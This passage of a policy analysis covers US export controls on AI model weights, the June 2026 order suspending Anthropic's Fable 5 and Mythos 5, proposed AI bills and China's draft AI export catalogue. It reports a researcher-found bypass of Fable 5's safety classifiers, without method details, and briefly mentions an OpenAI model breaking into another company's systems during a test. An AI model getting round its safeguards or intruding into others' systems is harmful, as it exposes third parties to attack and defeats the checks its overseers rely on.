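The first condition made a company's home country matter more than its security. An American company could have stored a controlled model without a licence in its own data centre in Warsaw if the building was secure enough, but a Polish company with an identical building next door would have needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial. BIS listed countries where the government had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted and where local firms would probably use AI to advance interests they shared with the United States. Only the first criterion concerns the risk of theft. The exception served a commercial aim as well as a protective one. BIS wrote that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that keeping the country's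 lead in AI was itself a matter of national security.

The security standards required a data centre to meet the requirements that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Rooms that housed the servers could have no windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling day and night or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed extra vetting.

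The operator also had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data. It had to work out the data rate each connection to the weights needed for its legitimate purpose and cap the connection at that rate. If someone could extract the full weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator could allow access only through a narrow programming interface that reviewers had checked for ways to steal the model.

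Copying a 2-terabyte model in six months requires a connection of about 127,000 bytes a second, or roughly one megabit a second. An ordinary 10-gigabit line in a data centre is about ten thousand times as fast, so almost any normal connection would have fallen under the stricter requirement. A thief using a slower connection would have needed more than six months to copy the file, giving the operator a reasonable chance of noticing.

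BIS put no new limits on hosted access. It presented apps and programming interfaces as the way for people worldwide to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. The rule also did not limit what American developers did within the United States. A company could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations, keep the weights in the country and sell access abroad without notifying BIS.

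### Foreign staff and models trained abroad

The rule waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or another listed country. An American developer could therefore let an Indian engineer on its permanent staff work with controlled weights in California. The waiver did not mention visiting researchers, and it did not cover employees of a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent were both outside the listed countries, such as an Indian company with a laboratory in California.

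BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained in their own countries. Its new foreign direct product rule treated a data centre as a kind of factory, with chips and servers as its major components. If these were advanced items under US export controls, any weights the data centre produced above the threshold were subject to US export law wherever they went. BIS argued that nobody could carry out 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

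A French laboratory that had trained such a model in Paris on chips subject to US controls could have used the licence exception to send the weights to a German company with a secure data centre. To send them to a Brazilian bank, it would have needed a US licence and faced a presumption of denial, even though neither party was American. The laboratory could not have avoided the rule by fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled equipment or storing its parameters in fewer bits, because BIS wrote that such changes would not affect its authority. The rule's weak point was its dependence on chips, since it would not have covered a country able to train a large model on hardware with no American technology.

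A foreign company might instead rent computers in the United States, train a model there and export the weights. BIS addressed this in its guidance to exporters on suspicious transactions. An American cloud provider that helped train a controlled model for a customer based outside the listed countries was to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning signs risked liability for aiding a violation.

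### The three exclusions

4E091 did not cover three kinds of model, even if their training took more than 10^26 operations: published models, published models with limited further training, and closed models weaker than the best published one.

The exclusion for published models applied the EAR's general exclusion for published material to weights. Offering weights for download did not always qualify them for the exclusion. WilmerHale noted that an open-weight model's eligibility would depend on its licence terms, because export law treats something as published only if people are free to pass it on.

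This exclusion produced the same odd result as the early rules on intrusion software. A developer needed permission to send a closed model's weights to one hospital in Brazil, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese government, could download them. The security standards for data centres stated that they did not prevent the intentional publication of weights.

The allowance for further training protected companies that adapted an open-weight model and did not publish the result. 4E091 counted all the training that went into a model, so without the allowance, a small firm that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a very large published model would have owned a controlled one.

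Sources differ on the size of the allowance. BIS's explanation of the rule gives a limit of 2×10^25 additional operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever is higher. The reference figure is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. ArentFox Schiff also gives 25% but gives the fixed number as 2.5×10^25. WilmerHale gives 10^25 or 10%.

In a hypothetical case, the most advanced published model took 3×10^26 operations to train, which is therefore the reference figure. One company trains it for a further 2×10^25 operations and another for a further 5×10^25. Both keep the resulting weights private.

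| Account of the allowance | Limit in this example | Further training of 2×10^25 | Further training of 5×10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS: 2×10^25 or 25% | 7.5×10^25 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| ArentFox Schiff: 2.5×10^25 or 25% | 7.5×10^25 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| WilmerHale: 10^25 or 10% | 3×10^25 | Within the limit | Over the limit |

The smaller amount of training needs no licence under any account of the rule. The larger amount needs one only if the allowance is 10%. BIS's own explanation carries more authority than a law firm's summary, but the wording of the control list entry would have decided any dispute. A company that planned to go beyond 10% would have been wise to ask BIS for a formal classification first.

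On BIS's figures, the allowance would have let a company train a published model further with at least twice as much compute as the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, though BIS described this as a relatively small amount. Someone could use a fraction of that compute to specialise a model in breaking into networks. A stronger argument for BIS's position was that anyone else could download the same base model and do the same.

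The last exclusion covered closed models weaker than the best published one. BIS reasoned that a hostile state has no incentive to steal a model when it can download a better one. To apply this idea, it again turned to training compute. If P stands for the reference figure, the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks, then a closed model trained with C operations needed a licence only if:

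C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ P

With P at 3×10^26, the control would cover a closed model trained with 4×10^26 operations but not one trained with 2×10^26. A developer could classify its own model, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide.

As training runs grow, a fixed limit of 10^26 operations goes from covering no models to covering every leading one, without any official deciding that it should. This exclusion offset that effect, since each stronger open-weight release could raise P and exempt more closed models. The publisher did not have to be American, so a Chinese company could have relaxed US export controls by releasing a good enough model.

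The formula did not fully match its rationale, because it compared models by training compute, whereas the argument about theft depends on what models can do. Suppose that Kimi K3, whose training may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations, were the most advanced published model, and that an American developer had a weaker closed model whose less efficient training took 2×10^26 operations. Nobody would gain much by stealing the American model. But if officials took Kimi K3's own training as the measure of P, the American model would still have needed a licence. More efficient training methods would have made such cases more common.

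### Why open weights stayed free

BIS gave several reasons for leaving open-weight models out of the requirement, besides the fact that published information lies outside export law. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret. It also found that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could use them to study AI safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build some of the leading translation applications. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers without asking the developer.

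The policy dates back to a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. The report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models. Officials would collect evidence on what the models could do and how they compared with closed ones, then check it against specified thresholds to decide when the risks justified a change of policy. BIS cited the report in its rule and repeated the commitment to monitoring.

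The main objection to the rule is that it required no licence for published weights, although BIS's reasons for restricting closed weights apply to them too. BIS presumed denial for closed models, which developers already had strong commercial reasons to guard, because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model and nobody could stop the copies from spreading. Publishing the weights has both effects immediately.

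In January 2025 BIS had reasonable grounds for excluding open-weight models from the control. The open-weight models of the time were weaker and none was known to have reached the threshold, so the exclusion did not free any model that the control would otherwise have restricted. Theft also differs from publication because the developer has not chosen it and may not have tested what the model could do if outsiders used it. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also have faced the constitutional challenge that encryption researchers raised in the 1990s, even if the case for protecting weights is weaker than the case for protecting source code.

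The answer becomes less convincing as open-weight models improve. The exclusion had no upper limit, so a developer could have published a model trained with 10^27 operations as freely as a small one. Monitoring would have helped only if officials could foresee the danger and write a new rule before the release, because they could not retrieve the copies afterwards. The NTIA's method works better for risks that build gradually across many models than for one release that turns out to be dangerous.

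### From non-enforcement to removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before anyone had to comply with the weight control, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce any part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had inherited, and planned to replace it. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Mondaq reports that officials thought it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Several large American technology companies had criticised the rule, while some AI companies had supported it. The objections were to the rule as a whole, and the most visible disputes were about chips.

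The text of the weight control remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a draft final rule for review. According to the government's published agenda, the plan was to rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework. BIS withdrew the draft in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Press reports on the draft, such as Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, covered its proposed conditions for large chip sales.

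Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the Commerce Department to send it to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it took effect, and gave Congress a chance to overturn it by a special procedure. The department had not sent it. It argued that the press release only began the process of repeal and told the public how officials would use their discretion over enforcement.

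GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May 2026, found that the planned repeal was not yet a rule, because the Commerce Department had taken none of the formal steps to carry it out. The order to stop enforcement was a rule, because it was final, applied to every company and changed what companies had to do in practice. GAO compared the order with a one-year grace period for student loans, during which borrowers still owed payments and interest still accrued. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had set aside the requirements entirely and predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO concluded that the department should have submitted the policy to Congress and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

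GAO has no power to order enforcement, so its decision did not restart it. The decision did confirm that for a year the law had required exporters to hold a licence for controlled weights, while the agency in charge had said it would not act against anyone who lacked one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The uncertainty affected cautious companies most, because they had to consider that a later administration might enforce the requirement.

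BIS ended the licence requirement for closed model weights in November 2026 with an interim final rule that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the new rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for 19 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The new rule's licence requirements cover chips and related equipment, and it does not replace 4E091 with another control on weights.

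The weight control lasted 22 months without being tested. If BIS was right that models would soon pass 10^26 operations, the first models to need a licence appeared while officials were ignoring the requirement. The episode gives no evidence on whether developers would have met the security conditions, whether foreign laboratories would have accepted US authority over their models, or whether 10^26 was a sensible threshold.

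If a control is introduced before a danger has arrived and covers no existing model, it burdens nobody at first, and companies can plan for it. But it is also easy to abandon. No exporter had yet built its business around the weight licence, and nobody could point to an attack it had prevented, so a new administration could shelve it along with the unpopular rules on chips.

The government continued to control models after it gave up the published rule. In June 2026, with 4E091 still in the code, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models through an unpublished letter. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the letter reportedly relied on controls aimed at military intelligence. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have allowed this, because it did not cover hosted access. Despite its faults, the rule specified in advance which models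 it covered and which countries developers could send them to, and developers could comment on it.

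## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order asked AI developers to cooperate with the government voluntarily. It instructs agencies to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

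The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or advance clearance for releasing them. This clause kept officials from using the executive order as the basis for a licence, but it did not change the Commerce Department's powers under export law. The voluntary framework did not yet exist when Anthropic released its new models, because agencies had 60 days to design it and only seven had passed.

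### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations responsible for critical software look for flaws before attackers have equally strong tools. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anthropic set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as well.

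Fable 5's safeguards mattered because anyone who could fully disable them would have had a tool much like Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Within days, Amazon researchers reported that they had found a way around some of these safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials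 had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The statement does not address the alleged refusal.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports, based on a copy that Bloomberg obtained, that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

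Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking internet connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer in Seattle also counted as a foreign person. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening, including American citizens, whom the letter did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

In the following weeks Anthropic changed its privacy policy to state that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the order. A host that must refuse foreigners has to ask every customer for proof of nationality, so a restriction on foreign access also reduces citizens' privacy.

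### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, whether other public models had the same ability, and what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to end the restriction, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

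Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days some Americans could use Mythos 5 but nobody could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. The government had a reason to allow Mythos 5 first, because it knew who would be using it. Semafor reports that officials had also worried about an earlier Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

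On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls that the 12 June letter had placed on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown.

Anthropic made several commitments to the government. It trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. It promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that the agencies can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also agreed to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, give them its reports on misuse before publication, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Lutnick wrote in a letter, quoted in ITPro's *Why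 the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, that Anthropic would "proactively detect and address security risks".

Reports differ on whether Mythos 5 remained restricted. ITPro described the restrictions as mostly gone, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick ending the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic's statements explain the difference. The company confirmed on 30 June that the export controls on both models had ended, but it had restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. In August it was still expanding the programme with the government, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

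Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners before the order. The legal restriction ended on 30 June, and the limits since then have been Anthropic's own policy. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers the latest version only to organisations that pass its verification programmes. The government did keep some influence over who joined Glasswing, without a published rule or a formal order.

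### Whether a hosted model is "technology"

Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve, or end up with, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither power covers everything a foreigner might do with an American product. The order could lawfully bind Anthropic's customers only if export law covers hosted models and treats using one as an export.

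Export law defines technology as information necessary ("required" in the EAR) for developing, producing or using some other item. The January 2025 rule put model weights in this category, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, call this a first and point out that the letter did not identify any item for which the models are necessary. The regulatory definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word does not refer to AI there.

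Rozenshtein considers another reading, in which the controlled technology is what the model writes. If Fable 5 produced working attack code, that code might be information necessary for using hacking tools that the EAR already cover. This reading has the advantage that answers, unlike the weights, reach the customer. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and that an answer nobody has requested does not yet exist. The reading also covers too little to support the order, because most people asked Fable 5 for things that no export rule restricts. Rozenshtein recognizes this problem and writes that, to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, which was the point the two sides disputed.

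The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the published exclusion because it had distributed Fable 5 so widely. That defence looks weak, since the hundreds of millions of people who could use the model could not obtain a copy or pass one on.

### Whether access is an export

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that letting a foreign customer run ordinary cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. According to the Mayer Brown lawyers, companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website after the June order. Fable 5's users never received its weights or code either. Reddie describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

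The deemed export rules, which require a "release" of technology or source code, support the same conclusion. The Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule in which the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

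The government would probably reply that a foreign laboratory could use its access for distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of this, so it could hardly have dismissed the risk. The Harvard Law Review answers that the chance of distillation should not make a conversation a release of the model, just as the chance of slow and imperfect reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release of source code. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be easier and more valuable than reverse engineering. But the government's argument would also make every foreign subscription to an American AI service an export, and BIS has never treated them that way. The 2025 rule on model weights did not control hosted access, and China made the opposite choice to Lutnick's when it drafted its controls in October.

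The House has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. A vote in one chamber is modest evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. But together with BIS's three opinions, it makes the order's reading of "export" hard to defend.

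### A worldwide ban on military intelligence grounds

The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could be useful to a hostile intelligence service, given what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities. But they object to the order's reach, for which they know of no precedent. Section 744.22 concerns the intelligence services of listed countries, whereas Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including a hospital in Norway.

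The government could reply that the section also covers diversion, in which an item goes to an acceptable customer but ends up with an unacceptable one. Lutnick's later letters do refer to "diversion risks". A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Norway, and a host has trouble telling who is using it. But the same officer could use a false American identity or an American accomplice, and the order placed no limit on Americans. The government could also have named the countries of concern and required Anthropic to verify customers elsewhere.

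Section 4817 has no such list of countries, so it better supports a worldwide restriction. Its weakness is procedural. The four House members asked whether the Commerce Department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that they believe the statute requires before officials can treat a model as an emerging technology. If it had not, they asked what authority it had to skip those steps.

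Other federal powers fit no better. American sanctions law covers some services, including certain cloud services under the Treasury's sanctions on Russia. But it forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include Fable 5's answers, according to the Harvard Law Review. Sanctions law also has no close equivalent to the is-informed letter.

The order had its strongest legal basis for Anthropic's foreign engineers who could open the weights, since showing them the weights probably counts as releasing technology. Rozenshtein points out that some of those engineers may have been best placed to fix the safeguards. The order seems to have gone beyond what export law allows by covering ordinary users, who received only the models' answers.

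### Legion's lawsuit

No court has decided these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its legal software on Fable 5. It asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed, among other things, that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion would first have had to persuade the court to hear that claim, because the act exempts BIS from the usual statute on judicial review.

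Legion dropped the suit after access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, quotes Legion's lawyer as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

Anthropic never sued over the order. HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider following its example, since negotiation may bring faster results than litigation. That is probably sound advice for a company that loses revenue every day a model is offline. But if companies negotiate instead of suing, the government can restrict a model for a few weeks, obtain commitments in return for lifting the restriction, and never have to defend its legal theory in court.

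### The case for speed

Writing a regulation normally takes months of notice and public comment, while a working bypass can spread online in hours. According to Sacks, officials had a warning from a partner that both they and Anthropic trusted, and had already asked for a fix. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Because Fable 5 was a hosted model, Anthropic could easily switch it back on if the officials were wrong, but nobody could undo an attack on a bank or a water system. The department's spokesman, Benno Kass, later cited the two weeks between the order and the partial release as evidence that the government had acted quickly.

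The strength of this argument depends on how much the bypass would have helped an attacker. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic's results are right, taking Fable 5 offline deprived attackers of very little capability.

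Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had an interest in the result. But the company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials gave no technical evidence to the contrary when they issued the order.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger officials described. An American criminal with a bypass is as dangerous to a hospital as a foreign one, yet the letter did not restrict Americans. They lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Otherwise, the company could have kept selling the allegedly unsafe product to all Americans.

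### Secrecy and lack of notice

Anthropic complained that the June order followed no transparent process and rested on a finding that would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone. No developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass. Anthropic did not object to the government having power over releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay days earlier that officials should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, provided the law guards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

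Lutnick's letter set no standard that other developers could follow. The order was to apply "until further notice", with no stated condition for ending it, and the public learned its terms from the press. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, so Anthropic could reasonably have expected a warning before an order to cut off access.

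Since then Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for judging bypasses. The draft scores bypasses on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond tools already available, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort it takes to turn them into real attacks, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. The companies' scale does not bind officials, but if officials used it, they would have to say which of the four criteria had alarmed them.

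The secrecy also added to suspicion about the government's motives. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling concerned a different department and measure, and it does not show that Lutnick acted from the same motive. Still, the government could have defended the June order more easily against suspicion of retaliation if the letter had given reasons.

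### The cost to allies

Foreign users had no say in the dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Some had been using them for defence, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing them set back allies' cyber capabilities. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to HEAL Security. After the second letter restored Mythos 5 to American organisations, Semafor found European officials frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions.

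Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country producing the models can cut off friends as well as rivals within days. They consider this a growing risk more than an immediate one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and unpatched software. They recommend that countries that cannot afford to train such models negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve.

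Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that the order drove customers towards America's competitors. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to the order. The marketing may well have been, but GLM-5.2 must have been trained before the order, and Chinese open-weight models were gaining users long before June. Their argument about trust is more persuasive. A foreign company choosing a supplier now has to consider that its AI service could be cut off suddenly, and lifting the order did not remove that risk.

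### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. According to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the White House had asked for a limited release at first because of the model's advanced abilities. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards a broad release in the coming weeks, and said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default.

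This was close to what the executive order of 2 June had envisaged, with early government access and a joint choice of first users. No licence requirement for GPT-5.6 has come to light, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary such a review can be when the Commerce Department has just shown what it can do to a company that disagrees. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products for two weeks. A request in those circumstances has much of the force of an order, but a company that complies has nothing to challenge in court.

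### Three bills that would create an express power

Lawmakers began looking for a clearer basis for such decisions. In July, Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test.

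By early December members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What the government could block | What else distinguishes it |
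|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Models it considers dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Dangerous models, and any advanced model released without approval | Developers must get permission first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a required limit | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

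Any of the three would avoid the argument over exports, because a power to block a dangerous model does not depend on whether answering a prompt from Toronto counts as an export. Such a power could protect people from American users as well as foreign ones.

The MONITOR Act would change developers' position the most. Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 on 9 June without the regulator's approval, so any delay in approval would have kept the company's model off the market. But prior approval might not have prevented the June dispute, because the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release, and Amazon's report came afterwards. Officials would still have needed to decide whether new evidence justified withdrawing a model already in use. If courts came to treat access to models as protected speech, the approval requirement would also need the safeguards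 that the Bernstein panel demanded.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without waiting, and the government would have to step in to stop it. This would burden developers less, but without binding safety standards, a company may not know in advance what would lead officials to act, which was one of the main complaints in June. How much companies knew would depend largely on whether the regulator published its criteria.

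The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest, because a limit on the growth of capabilities could constrain a developer before it had a finished model to release. Evaluators inside Anthropic might also have been able to check the Amazon report before anyone ordered a shutdown. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

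## China's draft export controls on AI models, October 2026

While members of Congress were drafting new powers over AI models, the Chinese government turned to an existing list, its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The first part names technologies that nobody may export, and the second, much longer part names those that need an export licence. The version in force dates from July 2025, when officials added several methods for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in batteries.

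The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly maintain the catalogue and have revised it several times since 2001. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which other countries have trouble getting elsewhere. The catalogue is based on China's foreign trade law and is separate from the country's controls on goods with military uses, so the ministries can list a technology that has no obvious connection with weapons.

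### The TikTok precedent

In August 2020, the first Trump administration was threatening to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. That month, the ministries added two AI technologies to the restricted part of the catalogue. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* identifies them as AI interactive interfaces and the personalised delivery of information based on data analysis. The second describes what a recommendation algorithm does when it picks a user's next video.

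A buyer of TikTok's American business would have wanted its recommendation algorithm, and ByteDance now needed a licence to transfer it. The requirement gave the Chinese government influence over a sale that the US government was trying to force. A recommendation algorithm has little use as a weapon, and the timing suggests that the ministries cared more about who would own it than about what a foreigner might do with it. Both entries are still in the catalogue.

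### What the ministries propose to control

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among the AI entries.

The bans cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) for use in such sensitive settings. Among the items that require a licence, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI chip designs, software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, tools that find security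 flaws, and translation technology for Chinese and ethnic minority languages.

For general-purpose models, the ministries propose to control "core technology". This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the underlying source code, the design of the network, and methods for training and running it efficiently. An exporter would need a licence for any of these if the model met at least one of three tests:

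- Its training took 10^26 operations or more, the figure that the United States used in January 2025.
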